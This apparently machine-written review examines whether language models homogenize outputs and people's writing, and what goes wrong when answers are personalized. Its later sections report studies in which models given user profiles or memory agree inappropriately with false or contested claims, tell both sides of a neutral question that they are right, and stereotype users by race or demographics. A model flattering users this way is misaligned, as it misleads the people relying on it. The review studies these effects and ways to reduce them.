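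The students took stories of 500 to 2,000 words from two Reddit forums and compared them with stories by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large. In the first test, people and models wrote stories from the same short prompts. The models' stories were more alike than people's in wording, style and embeddings. On one measure, style variation was 2.11 for people and between 0.34 and 0.50 for the models.

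In the second test, the models received the first halves of 100 human stories and wrote the rest. The human and model texts now overlapped completely in meaning, as measured by embeddings, and style varied more in the models' texts (1.67–2.40) than in the human ones (1.49). Giving the models 30% or 70% of a story instead of half made little difference. The models still repeated short phrases slightly more often than people did.

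But the two tests differ in more than the amount of context. In the first, the students compared stories that all answered the same prompt. In the second, each text continued a different story, so a model only had to stay on the subject to produce 100 different texts. The second test shows that models don't write the same ending for 100 different beginnings, but it doesn't show what would happen if 100 people with different profiles asked for a story about the same thing.

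The models were also given a lot of context. Even 30% of a story in this collection is 150 to 600 words by a person who has already chosen the characters, setting and tone, and few requests contain that much. In both tests, the models' stories still resembled each other in tone, because they were more often cheerful than the human stories. About 30% of the human stories had a negative tone, and the models wrote fewer such stories even when given the beginning of a human story.

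### Users with profiles and conversations

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how information about real people affects models' answers. The study took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions about values. The models received either no information about the person, a short profile with facts such as age and education, or an invented conversation about careers or investments based on that profile.

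The researchers measured how closely each model's answers correlated with the person's own (1 is a perfect match). They also measured how often the model's answers were closer than the person's to the centre of the person's demographic group. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer than the person about half the time. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Match: no information | Match: profile | Match: conversation | Nearer the group's centre: profile | Nearer the group's centre: conversation |
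|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |

With a profile, all four models matched people better, but mostly by moving towards what is typical of their group, which Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping. Some stereotyping is unavoidable, because a few demographic facts don't show how a person differs from others who share them. The best guess is then close to the group's centre, and good guesses will vary less than the people do. Whether or not it is avoidable, stereotyping gives two people with similar profiles more similar answers than their real views would justify.

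Conversations reduced the pull towards the centre in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues see this as a sign that conversations preserve individual differences better. But with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the answers matched the person less well than answers written with no information about the person, so answers can move away from the group without moving towards the user. In a check with 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models moved away from the group's centre, but the check measured only that distance, not whether the answers suited the person.

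Giving a model more information about each person does not always make its answers differ more from person to person. When the researchers added some of a person's values to GPT-5.1's profile as a "memory", the share of answers nearer the group's centre rose from 81% to 93%. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that richer descriptions of simulated people soon stop adding variety to their opinions. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's predictions varied less than people's real responses even when it had information about each person's behaviour.

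Differences between groups can also be smaller in models' answers than in people's. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that a model often gives very similar answers when it plays groups that disagree strongly in surveys. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' responses correlated more with one another (0.72) than with people's (0.47), and varied less than people's whichever cultural persona the model adopted.

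These findings are evidence against the claim that a little context removes the problem. But the models were predicting or imitating people, which users seldom want. A retired teacher who asks for a dinner idea wants a dish that suits them, not a prediction of what a retired teacher would name.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, come closer to ordinary use. They had 25 models present five facts on each of 15 topics to 100 invented users with different backgrounds. Similarity across users averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 depending on the model. These figures come from a different embedding model, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones. The researchers also repeated each request 100 times for a single user, to separate the effect of the user's background from chance. They concluded that a user's background can change the content of an answer as well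 as its framing. A low score is worrying here because people who ask for facts on the same topic have good reason to expect the same ones.

A test of homogenization needs that control. If answers to different users are at least as alike as repeated answers to one user, the context is having no effect. If they are less alike, a comparison with swapped profiles can show whether the differences suit the users. None of these studies made both comparisons with real users' memories and everyday requests, so it remains uncertain how alike the answers people get are in practice.

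### When people type the same few words

If two people open a new chat with memory turned off and type "write a metaphor about time", the model receives the same input from both, so any difference between their answers has to come from sampling. Most of the time, both answers will compare time to a river. The tests that use a single request without context measure what these users experience.

Small differences in wording may not make answers differ much. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrases of a request could still lead to answers with identical phrases. A memory about the user may not make a difference either if it is irrelevant to the request. For example, knowing that someone is vegan gives a model no reason to choose a different metaphor. A profile can also change every user's answers in much the same way, as it did in Harry and colleagues' test of "state-blind" models.

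One answer can dominate even if only a large minority of requests lack useful context. Suppose a question has ten good answers. Half of users provide useful context, and their answers are spread evenly over all ten. The other half provide none, and 80% of them get the same answer. Overall, 45% of users then get that answer, while about 6% get each of the other nine. If only a tenth of users provided no context, 17% would get the most common answer.

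Memory can also make the answers a single user receives more alike. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve stored facts too readily, which can make answers to related questions very similar. An assistant that remembers a user's love of sailing may use sailing metaphors for time, grief and marriage. A comparison between users would not detect this repetition, because that user's answers would still differ from everyone else's.

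A developer could vary the input artificially when a request comes without context. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) tested this with 100 requests for ten-item lists, repeating each request 100 times. Putting an unrelated random word or sentence before the request increased the number of different items, even with the temperature already at 0.9. The added variety technically comes from input sensitivity, because the model responds to a different input each time. But the random text contains no information about what the user wants, so the answer they get still depends on chance.

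## What shared models do to the variety of people's own work

People often take just an idea or a sentence from a model's answer, or rewrite its draft, so similar answers need not lead to similar work. How similar the work is depends on how much of the finished text comes from the model and how much the model's help differs from person to person.

### Essays and stories written with a model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could request five possible continuations at any point. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and each model wrote about a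 third of the text in its essays.

Another model then summarised every essay as a list of key points, and the researchers measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped within a topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The two models contributed about the same amount of text, but InstructGPT offered less choice, as the five continuations it showed at once had an overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

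The extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT supplied. The writers' own phrases were no more repetitive than when they worked alone.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested AI help with ideas instead of sentences. Some people wrote a short story unaided, while others could see one AI-generated plot idea or up to five. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained most. But these stories were more alike. Across all 293 stories, the average similarity to the group's average story was 89.96 on a 100-point scale without AI, 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 higher with up to five.

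Those increases are at most 1% of the baseline score. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites them as 10.7% and 8.9%, which must use a different base. A one-point change is still larger than it looks, because short stories on a common theme all score high. In Wan and Kalman's experiment, unaided stories ranged only from 85.5 to 93.5.

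### Giving writers more varied ideas

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories had converged because every writer received ideas from the same prompt. They wrote profiles of ten invented storytellers, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean and an entrepreneur from North America, and had GPT-4o produce 30 plots in the style of each. Plots from different storytellers had an average similarity of 82.9. When they ran a prompt from the original experiment 30 times, the plots scored 91.0.

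They then gave randomly chosen plots to new writers and collected 97 stories. Similarity to the group's average was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. These differences could be due to chance, and the study was too small to show whether the varied plots made the stories more diverse than unaided ones. But it is evidence against a loss of diversity as large as the original one, because the 95% interval for one plot's effect on similarity, roughly −1.4 to +0.4 points, excludes Doshi and Hauser's increase of 0.87.

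However, no group in the new experiment received plots from a single prompt. Comparing varied with uniform ideas therefore means comparing two studies that used different writers and different versions of the model, and either difference could explain part of the change.

### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, compared three kinds of help within one experiment. They recruited 419 people, of whom 247 passed the attention check and produced two usable essays, one argumentative and one creative. Each person had about five minutes per essay and worked in one of three conditions:

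- no AI;
- one general assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or ChatGPT (GPT-5.2);
- both assistants, each with its own role.

For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on craft and structure. Both commented on the text as it developed, in messages of up to 50 words.

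A model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these points were in meaning across people who had answered the same question.

| Help | Similarity of ideas across writers | Essay quality compared with no AI, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two assistants with roles | 0.737 | +0.23 |

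The ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with no AI (p = 0.033), while two assistants made no detectable difference compared with no AI (p = 0.95). The direct comparison between one assistant and two gave p = 0.065, so the difference between them may be due to chance, and these results don't establish that a second assistant prevents the loss of variety.

The experiment also changed both the number of models and their instructions, so specialized roles might have worked just as well with a single model. It probably understates the effect of one shared model, because some people in the one-assistant group had Claude and others had ChatGPT.

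But more people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and they found a single assistant more helpful. One participant complained that suggestions popping up from both assistants made it harder to focus.

### Who writes the final version

How much of the text people write themselves matters at least as much as how varied the AI's help is. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment on advertisements in which similarity rose by 60% when AI wrote the text and by 32% when it only reviewed the person's draft.

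Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined this more systematically. They collected 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses under eleven arrangements, which differed in who supplied the ideas, who wrote the draft and who finished it. They also worked out how diversity changes as more people use AI. If a share x of people use it, two people picked at random may both work alone, may both use AI, or may be one of each. The average difference between their work is therefore

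D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(alone) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between) + x² × D(AI)

D(alone) is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, D(AI) is the average difference between two made with AI, and D(between) is the average difference between a piece made with AI and one made without. If AI-assisted work is unlike anything people produce alone, the first users can make the whole collection more diverse even though their own pieces resemble one another. Diversity falls later, once so many people use AI that pairs of AI-assisted pieces become common.

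For most of the study, the researchers simulated AI adoption by mixing work from people who had to use AI with work from people who had no access to it. In a smaller test on hypotheses, participants could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity of everyone's answers | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the answer and the person copies it | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
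| AI writes a draft and the person finishes it | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
| AI gives ideas and the person writes | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

The last three columns are percentages of the result without AI. Diversity was within three percentage points of what the simulated mixing predicted. With copying, diversity fell to 84%, although only half the participants used AI. If AI answers differed from human answers as much as human answers differ from each other, the formula implies that the AI answers were only about 36% as diverse as the human ones.

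In this test, diversity did not fall when people wrote the answer themselves from AI ideas. In the main study, the same arrangement raised diversity above the human level for hypotheses and left it slightly below for stories. In most arrangements, diversity was also higher when the help came from five models and many personas than when it came from one model.

Repeated exchange may also change how varied the work is. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared human, AI-only, and mixed networks whose members produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed network began near the human level and ended with the most varied stories.

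### A model of converging styles

Writing experiments usually last minutes, while people may use an assistant for years. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) work out mathematically what could happen if writers and models kept influencing each other.

They represent a style as probabilities over features such as word choices and sentence structures. An author who introduces a contrast with "but" 70% of the time and "however" 30% of the time has the style (0.7, 0.3) on that feature. Each author has a current style p and a fixed preferred style r, and the language model they use has a style q. At each step, the author's style changes to

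(1 − α) × p + α × [(1 − λ) × r + λ × q]

The number α sets how quickly the author adapts. The number λ measures how much the author conforms to the model. At 0, the author aims only for their own preferred style, and at 1, only for the model's.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, everyone uses the same model and it never changes. In the second, everyone uses the same model, and its developer keeps retraining it on the users' average style. In the third, each author has a personalized model, which changes to

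β × q + (1 − β) × [ρ × (the author's style) + (1 − ρ) × (everyone's average style)]

Here β is how much of its old style a model keeps, and ρ is the degree of personalization. At ρ = 1, each model learns only from its own author. At ρ = 0, every model learns from the same average, which is equivalent to sharing one retrained model.

If all authors have the same λ, the distance between any two authors' styles settles at a fixed fraction of the distance between the styles they prefer. That fraction is 1 − λ with a shared model and (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) with personalized ones. Retraining a shared model on their text changes the style they converge toward, but not how far apart their styles end up.

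The researchers also simulated 100 authors with ten features and different levels of conformity. They measured diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors, which is zero when two styles are identical. After 200 steps, diversity had fallen from about 0.175 to 0.057 at ρ = 0, 0.095 at ρ = 2/3 and 0.171 at ρ = 1.

The result at ρ = 1 follows from the assumptions. The author is always drawn back towards a fixed preferred style, and the language model copies the author, so both end up at that style. The simulation drew the initial and preferred styles from the same distribution, so diversity had to end near its starting level. The figure confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how well real personalization works.

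### Why people may conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose how far to conform to a fixed shared model. Writing close to the model's style brings a reward of strength b, because readers may find it clear and polished. Departing from one's preferred style brings a penalty of strength c, and standing out from other authors brings a reward of strength θ.

When these strengths are the same for everyone and b is greater than θ, each author does best with

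λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The level that would be best for all authors together has 2θ in place of θ, or is zero if b is at most 2θ. The value of distinctiveness counts twice because the contrast between two authors benefits both. If one newspaper columnist gives up an unusual style, the others stand out less too, but the columnist who conforms considers only their own loss.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1. Each author moves two thirds of the way to the model's style, although all would be better off if everyone moved only halfway. They therefore keep a third of their distinctiveness instead of half. Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity here by squared distance, so the best outcome has (1/2)² / (1/3)², or 2.25 times, the diversity of the actual one. They call this ratio the *price of monoculture*. If b is 2, everyone moves halfway when nobody should move, and the ratio is 4.

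If nobody values distinctiveness, θ is zero, the price is 1, and convergence is just useful standardization. The paper estimates none of the three strengths from data, so it shows how over-conformity could arise but doesn't establish that it does. Doshi and Hauser similarly compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI ideas but the range of stories narrows.

The argument also depends on authors standing out in different ways. If two authors share a quirk and one drops it, the other may become more distinctive. But the calculation includes only effects on authors. If readers also benefit from variety, as defenders of output diversity argue, the gap between what authors choose and what is best for everyone is wider.

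### How far the assumptions hold

The first assumption is that people's own style becomes more like the model's. Padmakumar and He found no such change in the sentences people wrote themselves, but they looked only at single sessions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports that traces of an author's native language are weaker in research papers written since language models came into use. Rewriting the abstracts with a model weakened these traces further, by more than the difference between the two periods. The paper treats the effect of this rewriting as an upper bound on AI's effect in practice, because many researchers don't use AI or use it only for some passages. Other changes in academic writing could also explain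 part of the difference between the periods.

The second assumption is that a personalized model learns faithfully from its author. The formula for the long-run distance between authors shows how much that distance depends on faithful learning. The table gives the share of their preferred distance that authors keep.

| Conformity, λ | Shared model | Personalized, ρ = 2/3 | Personalized, ρ = 0.9 | Personalized, ρ = 1 |
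|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 43% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14% | 34% | 100% |

For people who rely heavily on the model, learning 90% from the author and 10% from everyone else is enough to remove most of the distance. Current systems may well fall short of 90%. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, for example, a short profile moved most models' answers towards what was typical of the person's group. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of individual writers' style is lost. Researchers train a program to recognize authors from their original messages, then check whether it still can after an assistant has rewritten those messages.

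The third assumption is that authors have a preferred style that never changes. Someone learning to write professional emails may have no such style, and may come to like whatever the assistant suggests. If authors aim only for their model's style (λ = 1) and each model learns only from its author, the author's and model's styles converge to a point between where they started. With α and β both at 0.25, about 31% of the original distance between authors is permanently lost, even though ρ = 1, because all the personalized models start from the same base model and it has a lasting influence on the authors.

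Finally, the mathematics covers style but not ideas. Two people might write about what schools should teach, one in short sentences and the other in long, chatty ones, and both might argue for lessons in personal finance because their assistants suggested it. This could happen even if a model copied each author's voice perfectly.

### What follows for the two designs

The evidence partly supports the output-diversity design. GPT-3's suggestions varied more than InstructGPT's, and writing with GPT-3 did not make essays significantly more alike. People accepted the two models' suggestions equally often. Varied plots and mixtures of models also seem to preserve variety in finished work. But in those two cases the variety came mainly from different prompts or models, because a post-trained model's outputs may vary too little when it samples repeatedly from one prompt. A developer could still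 get the effect of a random draw by randomly giving each user's request a different brief.

The share of people who use AI also affects which kind of variety helps. When half of them use it, the formula gives D(between) twice the weight of D(AI), so help that leads people away from what they would write unaided can add more diversity than help that differs between users. As adoption approaches 100%, only how much the help differs between users still matters.

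The case for the input-sensitivity design rests on theory, because none of these experiments fitted the help to each writer and then compared the finished work across writers. Studies of personalized writing tools tend to measure whether the tools help the individual. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that asks about the relationship and situation behind an email and saves the user's successful wording for later. Drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot, and people finished later emails 42% faster. In earlier interviews, one person wanted a tool to remember that they always replace "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting. Such a tool should keep greetings varied, but it might still give many users the same reasons for turning down an invitation.

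The missing study would follow people for months as they use their own accounts, with memory on, for their own work. It would need to measure ideas as well as style, and include some people whose assistant has no information about them. Experiments that set everyone the same task may exaggerate homogenization, because people who write about their own jobs and families start from different material. But they may understate it if people in the "no AI" group secretly use AI. Wan and Kalman removed three participants who admitted to this, and others may have done it without admitting it.

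## What can go wrong when answers are fitted to the user

Help fitted to each writer might keep people's work distinct, but a model that adapts to people can also adapt to their mistakes. "Prefers short answers" and "believes the moon landings were faked" appear in the model's context in the same form, without a label showing that the model should follow the first and correct the second.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed the preferences in a set of user profiles, so that someone who had favoured option A now favoured B, and 94.8% of the models' answers switched sides too. A user choosing between two holidays would want this, but these questions called for a neutral answer, so people on both sides would have been told they were right.

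### Wishes, circumstances and beliefs

Suppose two people ask whether to put their savings into shares. One would hate to lose any money, and the other accepts losses for the chance of growth. A model can reasonably recommend a savings account to the first and shares to the second, because their values differ. But the facts are the same for both, so if the second person believes that shares never lose money over ten years, the model should correct them. The main US share index lost money from 2000 to 2009, even with dividends.

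An answer may depend on what users want and on their circumstances, but its factual claims should not depend on what users believe. Circumstances can change the facts that matter. For example, a dish with peanuts is dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy but safe for most other people. Beliefs can still affect where an explanation starts and how gently it corrects the user.

*OP-Bench* distinguishes three kinds of sycophancy in systems with memory: accepting false facts, confirming memories that the system does not hold, and endorsing exaggerated claims about values. For example, if a user who values thrift says that anyone who eats out is irresponsible, the model can suggest cheap dinners without endorsing that judgement. A model can also mislead with true statements by choosing only those that support the user's side, so checking each sentence for accuracy is not enough.

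### Agreement with claims that need correcting

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much stored information adds to sycophancy. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when a claim called for correction, qualification or resistance, so confirming a correct claim did not count.

The researchers created 3,298 messages from 953 invented people. Each message was designed to get a model to agree, and the researchers labelled the claim it contained, for example as false or contested. Fourteen models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the messages under 13 conditions. The context in each condition was fixed, and the models wrote only the final reply. Another model graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was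 inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

The context could include a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. These belonged either to the person the message was written for or to someone chosen to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. A long run of mathematics, science and coding questions controlled for length.

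| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| Another person's profile | +0.3 (may be chance) |
| The user's conversation | +1.7 |
| Another person's conversation | +2.2 |
| The user's conversation mixed with technical questions, about half personal | +2.6 |
| The same mixture, about a tenth personal | +2.4 |
| Technical questions only | −1.5 |
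| The user's profile, then technical questions | +2.4 |
| The user's profile, then the user's conversation | +3.5 |

Giving models the user's profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 tested, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). On factual claims, the average rate rose from 16.6% to 21.7%. Without any personal information, the models' rates already ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so the choice of model can affect the rate more than whether the model has a profile.

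### Whether tailoring is the cause

The results suggest that tailoring is part of the cause of the increase, because a profile raised agreement only when it fit the message. Another person's profile had no detectable effect. Length alone does not explain the increase either, because the technical questions slightly reduced agreement. But a matching profile may also make the user's claim look more credible. If a retired nurse insists that antibiotics cured her cold, her occupation gives the model a reason to defer to her that an accountant's profile would not.

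Tailoring explains the effect of conversations less well. Another person's conversation increased agreement slightly more than the user's own, even though the two people had little in common. A conversation that was only a tenth personal had about as much effect as one that was half personal. Perhaps friendly, personal exchanges make a model more agreeable, whoever they are with. If so, giving the model more accurate memories would not solve this part of the problem.

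The people and messages were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, or memory profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

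When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no history, 30% of its replies suggested no fault on the user's part. A memory profile raised that rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Conversations unrelated to the user also increased agreement in some models, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. That again suggests a cause other than tailoring. However, these conversations covered general facts and writing tasks, so the increase conflicts with the small fall that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found after technical questions.

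The effects of personalization may also depend on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personalization generally increased emotional validation. It also made models more likely to challenge users' assumptions when giving advice, but when they acted as social peers, they gave up their positions more often if the user's objections were heavily personalized. The result for advice is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' findings, but the two studies measured different things, and a model can challenge an assumption while still avoiding telling users that they behaved badly.

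### Five days of relationship advice

Agreement is only one concern, because people might also become attached to a model that remembers them, rely on it too much or tell it more than they intended. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested these possibilities. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as boundaries and how they show affection.

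The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, it received summaries of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it had a description of the person from the start, based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies. People in both personalized groups rated their chatbot much more personalized than the control group did.

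| Outcome | Control group | Memory group, compared with control | Survey group, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Seeing it as competent and useful | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Disclosures counted in the transcripts | Rose | Rose faster | No clear difference |
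| Willingness to take its advice | Rose | Lower on day one | Lower on day one, then rose faster |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | Fell | No clear difference | Did not fall |
| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Rose | Ended lower | Ended lower |

The first three outcomes changed with repeated use alone. Closeness, for example, rose by about 0.15 points a session in every group. This is evidence that personalization is not what makes people attached to a chatbot, at least over five days. But no group went without a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

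Personalization did not always increase the chatbot's influence. Both personalized groups were less willing to take its advice after the first session. In the memory group, the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so knowledge of the user can't explain this. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the instructions to personalize, which were the same for both groups.

In a separate test of over-reliance, people judged the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group, though the memory group accepted more of the plausible ones.

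The memory group's disclosures are more worrying. Its members revealed a growing number of personal details but did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. Average disclosures were 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction.

Many of the differences between groups come from exploratory analyses, in which some results will look significant by chance. But the survey group stayed as comfortable asking human experts as before, while the other two groups became less so, and this difference remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine than one that recalls earlier conversations, and so less like a substitute for a person.

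### Guessing who the user is

The chatbots in *Tailored to you* had instructions not to speculate about users beyond the information they received. Other systems may infer a user's identity from how they write, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that users may not know this is happening.

Such guesses can be much less reliable for some groups than for others. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's race from the text of their posts. Only Claude gave enough answers to analyse. It was right 79% of the time, but 79% of the people were White, so always guessing "White" would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White people but did little better than chance for every other group. A system that tailored its answers to these guesses would often assume the wrong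 race for users who are not White.

A correct guess can also lead to a stereotyped answer. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) examined which venues models recommend to people with different demographic profiles. When no budget was stated, 13 comparisons between groups showed significant differences, for example in price or popularity. Eight of the 13 remained when the budget was stated, so the models were probably not just allowing for what people could afford. The remaining differences could still reflect real differences in taste, since the study didn't ask people which venues they liked.

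The case against tailoring is clearer in housing. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) found that models sorted recommended locations by the user's race without being asked to. US law forbids estate agents from steering people this way. Some models still recommended same-race areas to Black and White users even when told what those users wanted from a home.

More capable models may not stereotype less. In Zhong and colleagues' study, adding a profile moved answers towards the group's centre for 28% of users with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and for about twice as many with the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model probably made little use of the profile at all. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) cautions that the results of all such tests can depend on how the model learns of someone's identity. A line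 in memory that states the user's race and gender is only one of several ways.

### Hearing only one's own views

Critics of personalization often warn that models will learn a user's views and give answers that favour them, and that the user's opinions will become narrower or more extreme as a result. There is evidence that models learn and favour users' views, but the effect on users' opinions is mostly conjecture.

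Jain and colleagues had students rate how well a model had guessed their politics from two weeks of messages. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The students then compared explanations of political topics written with and without their message history. The history moved explanations closer to a student's views only when the model understood those views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

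Personalization can also reduce the options a user sees. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 requests for advice, combined with 50 user profiles. They collected the different suggestions and determined which would be useful to each user. The models' answers contained 71–87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34–53% with one. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. A shorter list may still serve someone better, and people's ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to these changes.

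*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that agreeable chatbots could create "personalized echo chambers" and harden beliefs over time, but presents this as a risk rather than a measured outcome. Testing it would require tracking the opinions of people who use tailored models and people who use untailored ones for months.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a chatbot's stance matters. People talked to a chatbot from their own political side or the opposing one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them. Chatbots whose stance was unexpected for their side reduced polarization. This doesn't show that ordinary tailored answers increase it. The experiment also suggests that a model can disagree without being unpleasant. People were less likely to notice disagreement from a chatbot on their own side, possibly because it was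 respectful.

### Limits, control and training

Defenders of input sensitivity can accept much of this evidence and still argue for restricting personalization rather than abandoning it. Gârbacea's bounded personalization is one such proposal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that personalization in products such as ChatGPT should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, which covers defaults that context can change. This limit is roughly right, but stating it does not ensure that a model follows it.

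When Wang, Wu and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed the user's profile before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. The instruction was less effective against deeper problems, such as sycophancy and less useful suggestions. GPT-5.4 mini's share of useful suggestions rose only from 39% to 45%, and its score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48. Without personal information, the figures were 87% and almost 100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead withholding the profile when a request calls for factual correction.

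Users could also have more control over personalization. Jain and colleagues propose showing the memory profile at the top of the chat, marking which details influenced each answer, and letting people turn personalization down. Akbulut and colleagues want people to be able to find and remove what they have shared, which would help those who disclose more than they realize. Participants in *PRISM-X* also preferred to supply information deliberately. Control is less effective against sycophancy, because people who enjoy agreement have little reason to turn it off.

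Developers can therefore also train against inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for its source in three sets of human preference data. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset but only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Often the user's claim was valid, so the preference was reasonable. But on false claims about moral or personal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Developers could check their data for cases where raters preferred agreement with a false claim, and give those cases less weight.

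The grading instructions given to AI judges can also encourage inappropriate agreement with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write instructions for rewarding values such as supportiveness, and some of these rewarded answers that "validate" users' views. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on instructions that favoured or opposed each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained to favour a value and 36.9% in those trained to oppose one. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce this effect, so the result shows a possible cause but not how common it is.

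Agreement rose only slightly in Claude 4.6 Opus and not significantly in GPT-5.1, which suggests that a model can have a user's profile without agreeing much more. But a model that ignored profiles would also pass these tests. To show that training has taught a model to distinguish a user's wishes from their beliefs, researchers would also need to check that it still follows the user's legitimate preferences.

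### Whether random variety would help

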